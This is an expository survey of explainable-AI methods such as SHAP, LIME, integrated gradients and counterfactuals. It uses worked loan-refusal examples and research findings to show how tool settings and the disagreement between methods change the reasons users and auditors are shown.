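# How explanation tools shape which reasons users and auditors see in machine learning systems

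## What explanation tools report, and to whom

An explanation tool is any method or interface that reports why a machine learning model gave an output. A bank may use one to explain why it refused a loan, a doctor to check a suggested diagnosis, and an engineer to find the source of an error. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with a built-in explanation component. Research on such tools is now called explainable AI, or XAI. Financial firms use them widely. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms already used AI. According to *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, 81% of those firms applied some explanation method.

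### One refusal, several accounts

The reasons given for refusing a single loan can depend heavily on which explanation tool is used. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) trained a credit model on data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. The model estimates an applicant's probability of default from twelve facts, including income, the amount requested, credit score and length of credit history. A simulated lender rejects every applicant whose estimated probability is above 23%. One of the rejected applicants had asked for $28,000.

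The researchers first applied SHAP, a widely used method that scores each fact about the applicant by how much it contributed to the refusal. Loan amount scored highest, as it did for three other refused applicants. Someone who saw only that ranking would not know whether asking for less money would be enough to get the loan approved.

They then found six counterfactual explanations, which are changes to the application that would have turned the refusal into an approval. In one, the applicant asks for an average amount, about $16,000 less. The other five keep the loan amount the same, but raise a below-average income to the average and change at least one other thing, such as the credit score or the length of the credit history, which was 92 months shorter than average.

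All of these calculations compared the applicant with the average borrower. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues instead used approved applicants with a similar profile as the comparison, the explanation no longer included the loan amount, even though the credit model and its refusal had not changed. Such applicants commonly ask for that much, so the gap in loan amount shrank from $16,122 to $123. But they earn far more, and the only explanation left was an income $32,568 lower than expected.

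Other tools would have given a different kind of explanation. IBM's open-source toolkit AI Explainability 360 includes a demonstration about credit applications. In the version that *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes, one screen lists past customers who resemble an applicant called Robert and shows whether they repaid. A refused customer gets a written explanation. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) reproduces one, which lists three factors that need to improve and advises the customer to start with the time since the most recent credit inquiry.

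The Lending Club model was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of twelve numbers into a probability. It is about as simple as credit models get, so the complexity of modern AI does not explain these differences. Both counterfactual accounts are accurate, since either a smaller loan or a much higher income would have brought approval. They differ because each answers a slightly different question about the same refusal, and the applicant did not choose which question was answered.

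### The main families of tools

A model is a function from inputs to outputs that a learning algorithm has fitted to past cases. A feature is one of its inputs, such as income, a word or a pixel. The output may be a probability, a label or a passage of text. Fernández-Loría and colleagues stress the difference between this output and the decision based on it. For example, a lender may accept a risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough. They construct a small example in which the feature that contributes most to the model's output makes no difference to the decision. A displayed reason is a factor that the tool shows as having led to the output, whether or not the model relied on it.

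Feature attribution scores each feature by how much it contributed to one output. SHAP averages a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near one input and takes the scores from that simple model. Stephenson Harwood lists feature importance and Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, as the most popular methods among the surveyed firms.

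A surrogate model approximates a complex model in a form that a person can read. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a decision tree, which expresses the complex model's behaviour as a chain of if-then-else rules. Those rules hold for the complex model only to the extent that the two models agree.

Heat maps mark the parts of an image or the words of a text that a method identifies as mainly responsible for the output. How finely the map divides the input affects which reasons people see. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) illustrates this with a fact-checking case about the Rodney King riots. Highlighting single words might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A method that looks for connected phrases might instead link "the most populous county in the USA" in one part of the text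 with "Los Angeles County" in another, which is closer to what a person would call a reason.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, usually close to the original, for which the model gives a different output. Many counterfactuals often exist for one output, and some tools, such as DiCE, are designed to return several diverse ones.

Instead of factors, example-based tools show cases, such as past applicants who resemble the current one or a prototype that represents a whole class. The reader has to work out what the cases have in common. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2019) added scores for the matching features because less experienced users might struggle with the cases alone.

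Language models can also give reasons in words. Some write a justification with a prediction or after it. Others write step-by-step text before the answer, called reasoning text or chain of thought. Researchers introduced reasoning text mainly to get better answers, as Sun notes, so its role as an explanation is something of a by-product.

Finally, some tools examine a model's internal parts. One technique searches for inputs that strongly activate a particular unit in a network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's internal activity as a few active units that people can try to label. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) consider sparse autoencoders best suited to developers. These tools need access to the model's internals, which a loan applicant does not have.

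### Computation, display and conclusion

Discussions of explainability often conflate what the model computed, what the tool displays and what the reader concludes. Faithfulness is the degree to which the display matches the computation. Martens and colleagues give a simple example of an unfaithful explanation, in which a refused applicant reads that "employment stability" counted against them although the model does not use it.

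Another of their examples is less clear-cut. A bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if her income had been higher, her job tenure ten years longer and the loan $100,000 smaller. The model would also have approved her if she had been a man, but the bank deliberately leaves this out. Everything the bank tells her is true of the model. An explanation can therefore be accurate and still mislead by omission, so a high faithfulness score does not guarantee that the reader has seen the reasons that matter.

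Users can also misread an explanation that is faithful to the model. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, cite research in which people looked at drawings of decision trees and assumed that the feature at the root, where the tree makes its first split, was the most important one. The drawings showed the models exactly, but their layout suggested an order of importance that the models do not contain. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) identifies a similar failure in highlighted text and attributes it to how well the user understands the model's reasoning. Sokol and Vogt conclude that researchers should test the calculation behind an explanation with algorithmic measures and its presentation with user studies, because success in one is little evidence of success in the other.

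Plausibility is another property of explanations, and researchers use the term for how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a text generator that learns from explanations written by humans. Its output will tend to sound right but might not reflect what the model did. They then imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since an unconvincing one would at least make the judge suspicious.

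Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define because nobody can directly observe how a language model reaches its answer, so researchers use indirect tests. Sun describes two common tests for explanations that highlight words. In one, a researcher deletes the highlighted words and checks whether the model's confidence drops. In the other, the researcher keeps only those words and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Because both tests remove words, the model receives text unlike what it normally handles, and its reaction may partly reflect that.

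The faithfulness measure in IBM's toolkit has a related weakness. It replaces one feature at a time with a value, chosen by the user, that is supposed to carry no information, then checks whether the model's confidence falls most for the features with the highest scores. A blank pixel is a natural choice for a black-and-white image, but income has no obvious equivalent, and the Lending Club case shows how much can depend on the substitute. Different tests may also disagree. Sun trained models to do better on particular measures of faithfulness for reasoning text, and the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures.

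### Who reads explanations

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) uses a review of legal requirements to identify four audiences for explanations: people affected by a decision, people who oversee or act on a model's output, data scientists, and those who check the system, such as regulators, judges and auditors. Dhar and colleagues identify nearly the same groups and add that one person can belong to several.

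People subject to a decision want to know why it went against them, and whether they can contest it or do better next time. They typically know little about lending or machine learning. A counterfactual explanation suits them if it describes changes they can make. According to *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019), being told that their credit score resembled that of another refused applicant is of almost no use to them. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". Applicants may be asking the second, which no tool of this kind can answer. A model can predict well from features that are only correlated with the causes of default. When it does, a faithful account of the refusal reveals little about the applicant's finances.

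A loan officer or doctor who receives advice from a model has to judge whether to follow it in each case. They know their own field better than they know the technology. Arya and colleagues suggest showing them similar past cases, which a loan officer can assess with ordinary professional knowledge.

Developers want to find and repair faults, so they need technical detail that would overwhelm the other groups. For a long time, they were also the main readers of explanations. Interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that engineers and data scientists mostly used explanations of single outputs to check models before release, and that organisations seldom passed these explanations on to end users.

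An auditor examines a model for faults, bias or breaches of rules, from inside or outside the organisation that runs it. Auditors usually come in after the model has made its decisions, and they need to know how it behaves across many cases, because a single refusal can look reasonable even when the overall pattern is unreasonable. Financial regulators have similar concerns. *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human, and calls it essential for accountability and regulatory compliance.

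These readers want different things, so it can be proper to show them different reasons. Fernández-Loría and colleagues think a comparison with the average borrower may be enough for an investor deciding whether to fund a loan, but they prefer a comparison with similar applicants for the person applying. The investor would then see loan size as a reason, and the applicant would see income. However, Arya and colleagues expect that a data scientist will usually pick the method for readers. *Information That Matters* (2024) concludes that current explanations rarely meet the needs of domain experts and people subject to decisions.

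Several choices come between a model's computation and the reader's conclusion. People choose the family of tools, the comparison values that stand in for missing features, and how many reasons to show and in what words. In the Lending Club case, changing either the family of tools or the comparison values was enough to change the reported reasons, even though the model stayed the same. Researchers can establish that much by calculation alone.

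Measuring how explanations affect readers requires experiments with people, and these are scarce. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but could identify only 128 (0.7%) that tested explanations on people. The true share is probably higher, because their search relied on particular phrases in titles and abstracts. An earlier survey they cite, covering 300 papers from leading conferences, found user tests in one paper out of five. Even among these 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the explanation explainable.

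## How the calculation decides which features appear as reasons

A hypothetical lender's model computes a score of 2 × income + savings, in convenient units, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 9. An applicant with income 3 and savings 1 scores 7, so the lender refuses. The reported reasons depend on the tool and its settings, as in the Lending Club case, but here a reader can check every step by hand.

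### SHAP and its background data

SHAP takes its arithmetic from game theory, where a Shapley value is a fair share of what a team of players earns together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the earnings. With n features, the score of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

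The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and s is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. In words, the tool reveals the applicant's features one at a time, records how much the output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the tool has to fill in values for the features it has not yet revealed. It takes these values from the background data, a set of reference cases that someone has to choose.

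Suppose that person chooses all applicants as the background, with an average income of 3, average savings of 5 and an average score of 11. The calculation starts from that average score. The applicant's income is also 3, so revealing it leaves the score at 11. Revealing the savings lowers the score to 7, so SHAP gives income 0 and savings −4. For a weighted sum like this one, the order in which features are revealed makes no difference, and each feature's SHAP value is its weight times the applicant's difference from the background average.

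If the background data are instead the approved applicants, with average income 6 and savings 2, the starting score is 14. Income contributes 2 × (3 − 6) = −6 and savings contributes 1 − 2 = −1. Income now accounts for 6 of the 7 points lost, whereas savings was the only reason for the refusal in the first display.

Both displays are exact, in that the scores in each add up to the gap between the applicant's 7 and the background average, which is −4 in one case and −7 in the other. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only one way of assigning additive feature scores has this property and two others: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The proof establishes how to divide the credit once v is fixed, but not how to choose v. Chen, Janizek and colleagues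 (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that turning a model into a game of this kind is the difficult part.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, therefore treat the background data as part of what SHAP measures. More computing time improves the estimate for a given background, but it would not reconcile the two accounts of the loan, since neither contains an error. Scores can also change noticeably from run to run. Summarising the background as a few cluster centres is a shortcut that makes them steadier, but Hwang and colleagues found that it can also move them away from the scores computed with the full training data.

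The zero for income means that the applicant's income is average. Readers can easily mistake it for a sign that income was irrelevant to the refusal, but one more unit of income would have brought approval.

### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Once the reference cases are chosen, the tool can use them to fill in an absent feature in two ways. It can draw values independently of the applicant's known features, or conditionally, using only values that fit those features. When features are correlated, the two procedures can give different reasons.

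Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give an extreme example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model returns the value of one feature, x1, and never uses a second feature, x2, which is an exact copy of x1 in the data. Both are equally likely to be 0 or 1. For instance, x2 could be gender and x1 some fact that happens to match it perfectly. For a person with the values (1, 1), the output is 1, compared with an average of 0.5.

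| Features known | Expected output, independent filling | Expected output, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where x2 alone is known. Independent filling draws x1 from the whole population, regardless of the value of x2. Conditional filling uses the fact that x1 must be 1 whenever x2 is 1.

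With independent filling, x2 adds nothing in either order, so it gets 0 and x1 gets the full 0.5. With conditional filling, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.25 over the two orders. Gender now appears as a reason, with the same attribution as the feature the model uses.

Independent filling measures how a program's output changes when someone changes one input and leaves the others as they are. Janzing and colleagues defend it on causal grounds, arguing that the inputs cause the output however the corresponding facts in the world are related, and that anyone can enter any combination of values. Chen and colleagues call this being "true to the model" and recommend it for people refused a loan, who need to know which changes would affect the lender's decision.

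They tested the recommendation on a logistic regression trained on Lending Club loans. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP score, set them to their averages one at a time in that order, and tracked the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent filling. This is weaker support than it seems, because in a linear model a feature's independent score is the change that comes from setting that feature to its average, so the test was almost bound to favor independent filling.

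Conditional filling measures how much an observer can learn about the output from a feature's value. Its defenders object that independent filling runs the model on impossible cases. In the example above, independent filling uses the model's output for people with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. No such people exist, so that output may be a poor guide to how the model treats real people.

Chen and colleagues call conditional filling "true to the data" and recommend it when the model is only a means of studying something else. They used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a type of linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP scores recovered more of the 40 genes than independent ones because they assigned importance to genes that the lasso had dropped.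 But independent scores improved when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, so the choice of model partly explained the earlier gap.

Conditional filling could also appeal to auditors. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, but when they included it among the features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it credit and the shares of the other features fell. They suggest that the same technique could expose a model that depends on an excluded sensitive feature through its correlates. The example of the exact copy shows the limit of this idea, because the scores would be 0.25 and 0.25 whether the model used only x1 or only x2. The scores show that the output is correlated with gender, which a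 simple correlation would also show, but they cannot show which of the two features the model uses.

A reader cannot tell from the name SHAP which procedure the tool followed. Lundberg and Lee define the method with conditional filling, then assume independent features to make the calculation feasible. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong, and that approximating the definition more closely therefore makes the tool worse. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds another option, which uses knowledge of how the features cause one another to include the effects that a feature has through other features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy. For a person who wants to change a decision, the case for independent filling is strong, because changing a feature that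 the model ignores has no effect.

### LIME and the size of the neighbourhood

LIME compares the case with variations of itself. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first break the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. The tool then creates many altered copies with some of the parts removed, runs the complex model f on each copy, and fits a simple model g to the results. It chooses the g that minimises

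Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, so g has to be accurate mainly for close copies. Ω penalizes complexity. In the original version it limits g to K features, whose weights become the displayed reasons.

A person has to choose the parts, the distance measure, the neighbourhood width σ, the number K and the number of copies. The width can change which features appear as reasons. In the loan example, LIME could explain the lender's yes-or-no decision using copies of the applicant with small changes to income and savings. If the neighbourhood is very narrow, every copy in it is also a refusal, so the simple model is flat and neither feature appears as a reason. A wider neighbourhood includes some approvals, and both features get positive weights.

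K sets how many features the explanation shows, so a reader who sees the top six words learns nothing about the rest, even if the model uses hundreds. The way the tool divides the input into parts can also prevent it from showing the true reason. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone covers the whole image, so no patch can account for the label. They also warn that a straight-line approximation may fail if the model curves sharply even near the case being explained, and suggest showing users how well the approximation fits.

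LIME can be informative despite these choices. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The top words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The list of words showed that the classifier relied on a useless rule, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

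Lundberg and Lee found that replacing the usual π in LIME's formula with a particular set of weights makes the fitted scores equal to Shapley values, and their Kernel SHAP algorithm uses these weights. LIME's own weights are rules of thumb, so its scores need not add up to the model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that weighting by distance made LIME's results fairly robust to the random choice of copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in those results that users should not overlook.

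### Gradients and the baseline

Neural networks allow a quicker calculation. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature, ∂F/∂x(i), is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. For the loan score, the gradient is 2 for income and 1 for savings for every applicant. Gradients plotted over the pixels of an image form a heat map.

A gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes in the input, so it can miss a feature's contribution when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though x alone raised the output to 1.

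Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα, for α from 0 to 1

In practice the tool computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line, averages the results, and multiplies the average by the feature's distance from the baseline. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs at x and x′, as they do in SHAP.

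The baseline is meant to represent the absence of any signal. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for photographs and a vector of zeros for text, and advise developers to check that the model's output for that baseline is close to zero. They concede that random noise would also represent an empty image, and that black may simply produce cleaner pictures. A pixel that is black in the photograph does not differ from a black baseline, so the formula gives it a score of zero even if the model relies on it heavily.

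In the loan example, income scores +6 and savings +1 if the baseline is an applicant with no income and no savings. Both now count in the refused applicant's favour, because the comparison is with someone who has nothing. If the baseline is the average approved applicant, the scores are −6 and −1, the same as SHAP's.

Outside linear models, integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed integrated gradients, consider a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). On the straight line from baseline to input, the first number is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values switch on one feature at a time, and the output rises only when both are on, so each gets half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat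 subjective".

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) hoped to justify integrated gradients by proving that it alone satisfies a list of reasonable axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves uniqueness from four different sets of axioms. Users can learn from these results which properties the method has, but they must still decide whether those properties suit their purpose and choose the baseline input that the method compares against.

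### Counterfactuals and the distance measure

A counterfactual tool looks for the input x′ nearest to x that gets the desired output. For the loan, it has to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to 2 × income + savings ≥ 9

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses counterfactual explanations as a way to understand, contest and alter automated decisions. The search for a counterfactual needs only the model's outputs, not background data. The applicant is 2 points short, so either one more unit of income or two more units of savings would be enough.

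The distance measure d determines which of these the applicant reads. If d adds up the changes, raising income by 1 is the nearest option. If d adds up the squares of the changes, which favours several small changes over one large change, the nearest option is 0.8 more income and 0.4 more savings. Many measures also adjust for how much each feature varies. Suppose savings vary four times as much as income among applicants, so a unit of savings adds a quarter as much to the total as a unit of income. The nearest option is then two more units of savings, and the explanation no longer mentions income.

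| Calculation | Setting | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | 2 | 1 |
| SHAP | Background: all applicants | 0 | −4 |
| SHAP | Background: approved applicants | −6 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline: zero income and savings | +6 | +1 |
| Counterfactual | Smallest total change | Raise by 1 | No change |
| Counterfactual | Smallest sum of squares | Raise by 0.8 | Raise by 0.4 |
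| Counterfactual | Savings weighted at a quarter | No change | Raise by 2 |

Every row correctly describes the same refusal. Since explanations can vary this much for a model with two inputs, it is not surprising that *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found frequent disagreement between methods on real models. A designer can narrow the choice of counterfactuals by fixing features that the applicant cannot change, but that is another human decision about which reasons may appear.

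### What attribution scores cannot tell a reader

In the loan model, a reader could work out each feature's weight from its SHAP score. For income, dividing the score of −6 by the income gap of −3 gives the true weight, 2. The division fails only when the applicant's value equals the background average. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that no such method is guaranteed to work for more flexible models, including moderately sized neural networks.

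"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves its main theorem for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the background data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

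Imagine a user who wants to learn from a score whether the model behaves in one way or another near the case, for example whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. The user may apply any rule to the score. Bilodeau and colleagues measure the rule by its specificity and sensitivity, the rates at which it correctly recognises each of the two behaviours for the least favourable model. They prove that

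specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the score and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

In a model with a single feature, completeness requires the feature's score to equal the model's output for the case minus its average output over the background data. Someone could alter the model far from the case, which would change that average, and therefore the score, without changing how the model behaves near the case. A suitable alteration can produce any score alongside any local behaviour, so a model that rises near the case and one that falls there can have the same score. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to allow such alterations, and background data that include some cases outside the neighbourhood of the case being explained.

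The theorem concerns guarantees across all models in the class, so SHAP could still usually work on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each, took 20 test examples, and found the true local behaviour by moving one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range. Then they checked whether the scores predicted which direction raised the output and which features the model was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not reliably, and no method did much better than chance on images.

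These results are consistent with SHAP calculating correctly, because SHAP describes how a case differs from the background, and the experiments tested conclusions about small changes to the case. But people do draw such conclusions from SHAP values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The zero for income in the loan example shows how that inference can fail.

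Their remedy is to test the model directly by changing the input and looking at the output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. A counterfactual search also tests the model directly, which is an advantage for people who want to reverse a decision.

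*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are correlated, no ranking can reflect the model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and place every feature above or below every other. The earlier example, in which x1 and x2 are exact copies, shows why. Training might produce a model that reads x1 or one that reads x2, and both predict equally well. A ranking that reflects the model has to put x1 first for one and x2 first for the other, so it changes with retraining. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many trained models and reporting such features as tied. The average is stable, but an applicant is refused by one particular model, and the tie does not show which feature that model used.

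### Testing whether a heat map depends on the model

The impossibility theorems apply to scores that faithfully follow from the model. Some heat maps have a more basic problem, which is that they hardly depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the heat maps before and after. The second shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a new network to memorise the false labels, and compares its maps with those of a properly trained network. A map that explains the model should change a great deal in both tests.

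Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which computes gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation failed. It follows the gradient back through the network but discards negative values, which makes its maps sharper and more attractive. The maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

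After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network, a viewer could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients heat map. But the signs of the scores had become unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The bird stays visible because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, and with a black baseline that factor is the photograph itself. They warn that an analyst judging by eye could accept such a map as a genuine explanation.

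Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the choice of images caused some of the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so maps for trained and untrained networks may both highlight it even if the method is sound. They designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, a network had to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks and highlighted the relevant photograph in the combined images.

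This reply shows that guided backpropagation maps can depend on the model, but on ordinary photographs of a single object, a viewer still cannot tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt that the tests can do much to separate good methods from bad ones. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and confirmed one of the original findings, that the maps from every method that left the gradients unmodified changed when the weights were randomized.

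Researchers have since adopted randomisation as a routine test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it with a refinement that averages the maps over noisy copies of the input to make the comparison more stable. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a version that randomises ten layers chosen at random. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing the tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can respond to every change in the model and still be useless for the task.

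## Disagreement between tools, and how one explanation is chosen

Krishna and colleagues coined the term "disagreement problem" for cases where different methods give different reasons for the same output of the same model. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 (88%) almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the results disagreed.

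All but one of the practitioners interviewed judged disagreement by which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. They said that raw scores from different methods are not comparable, since LIME reports the coefficients of a fitted model and SHAP reports shares of the output. One practitioner had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one counting a past bankruptcy towards refusal and the other counting it against.

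### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, compares the k highest-ranked features in two explanations:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Signed rank agreement, the strictest measure, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position and sign in both lists. Suppose one method attributes a loan refusal to low income, a large loan and a short credit history, and another attributes it to low income, a short credit history and the applicant's age, each in order of importance. All of these features count against the applicant, so the signs match. With k = 3, feature agreement is 2/3, because income and credit history are in both lists. Signed rank agreement is 1/3, because only income has the same position in both.

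The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and Gradient × Input (which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value). They used two tables of personal data, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs. For methods that rely on sampling, they raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or well beyond the usual recommendation. Sampling noise should therefore explain little of their results.

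Agreement was lowest on the news articles. Signed rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so fewer than one word in ten matched in both rank and sign. The methods agreed more on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants that has only seven features. Still, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, which means that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods agreed less on German Credit, a dataset of loan applications with twenty features, than on COMPAS.

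The highest and lowest agreement between tools both occurred on the photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90, whereas integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had almost none (0.001). But LIME and KernelSHAP scored large segments of each picture, and the other two scored single pixels. Neighbouring pixels can swap ranks without visibly changing a heat map, so the 0.001 figure probably overstates how different the maps look.

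### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, to each compare five pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS. For every pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant on whom the two agreed most, measured by rank correlation. Participants still said in 68% of their answers that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

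Participants who saw a disagreement had to say which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". They picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it, compared with 7.0% for Gradient × Input. The most common reason, given in 33% of answers, was that one method was inherently better because of its theory or its more recent publication. In another 32% of answers, participants favoured the explanation that fitted their intuition, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for tabular data.

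Intuition is the only one of these grounds for choosing that concerns the explanation displayed, and it favors explanations that seem plausible. If a model relies on something it should not, a faithful explanation will look odd, and a reader who trusts intuition may discard it. Choosing by a method's reputation has a different weakness, since it does not depend on what the explanation shows. Integrated gradients was among the four most popular choices, and 86% of the reasons given for choosing it were that its paper was better. Yet on COMPAS its explanations consistently agreed closely with those of Gradient × Input, the least popular method, so the content of the explanations can account for little of the difference in popularity.

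Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses showed practitioners either using arbitrary rules of thumb or not knowing how to resolve disagreements. This second 86% figure represents 12 of the 14 people who described disagreements in their own work, in answer to the study's final question. Of the 25 participants, five had never used explanation methods and one declined to answer, and only 14 of the remaining 19 had met disagreements. Seven of those 14 relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The responses show that some people who know these tools choose arbitrarily, but the sample is too small to estimate how common this is. A lender with a stake in the answer would have the same freedom to choose which explanation to use.

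### One method, run again

Even a single method can give different explanations for the same output. Hwang and colleagues often got different reasons when they reran SHAP on the same model and the same person, a result they call explanation multiplicity. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any output with several equally plausible explanations.

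Their design uses two random seeds, numbers that fix a program's random choices. One seed controls the training of the model, and the other controls which background cases SHAP draws. Changing one seed at a time separates the effect of retraining the model from the effect of rerunning SHAP on the same model. The researchers used 100 background cases, as SHAP's official tutorials commonly do, and five runs for each setting, which gives ten pairs of explanations to compare for each person. Retraining generally made the larger difference on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, while rerunning SHAP did on two datasets of about 45,000 cases.

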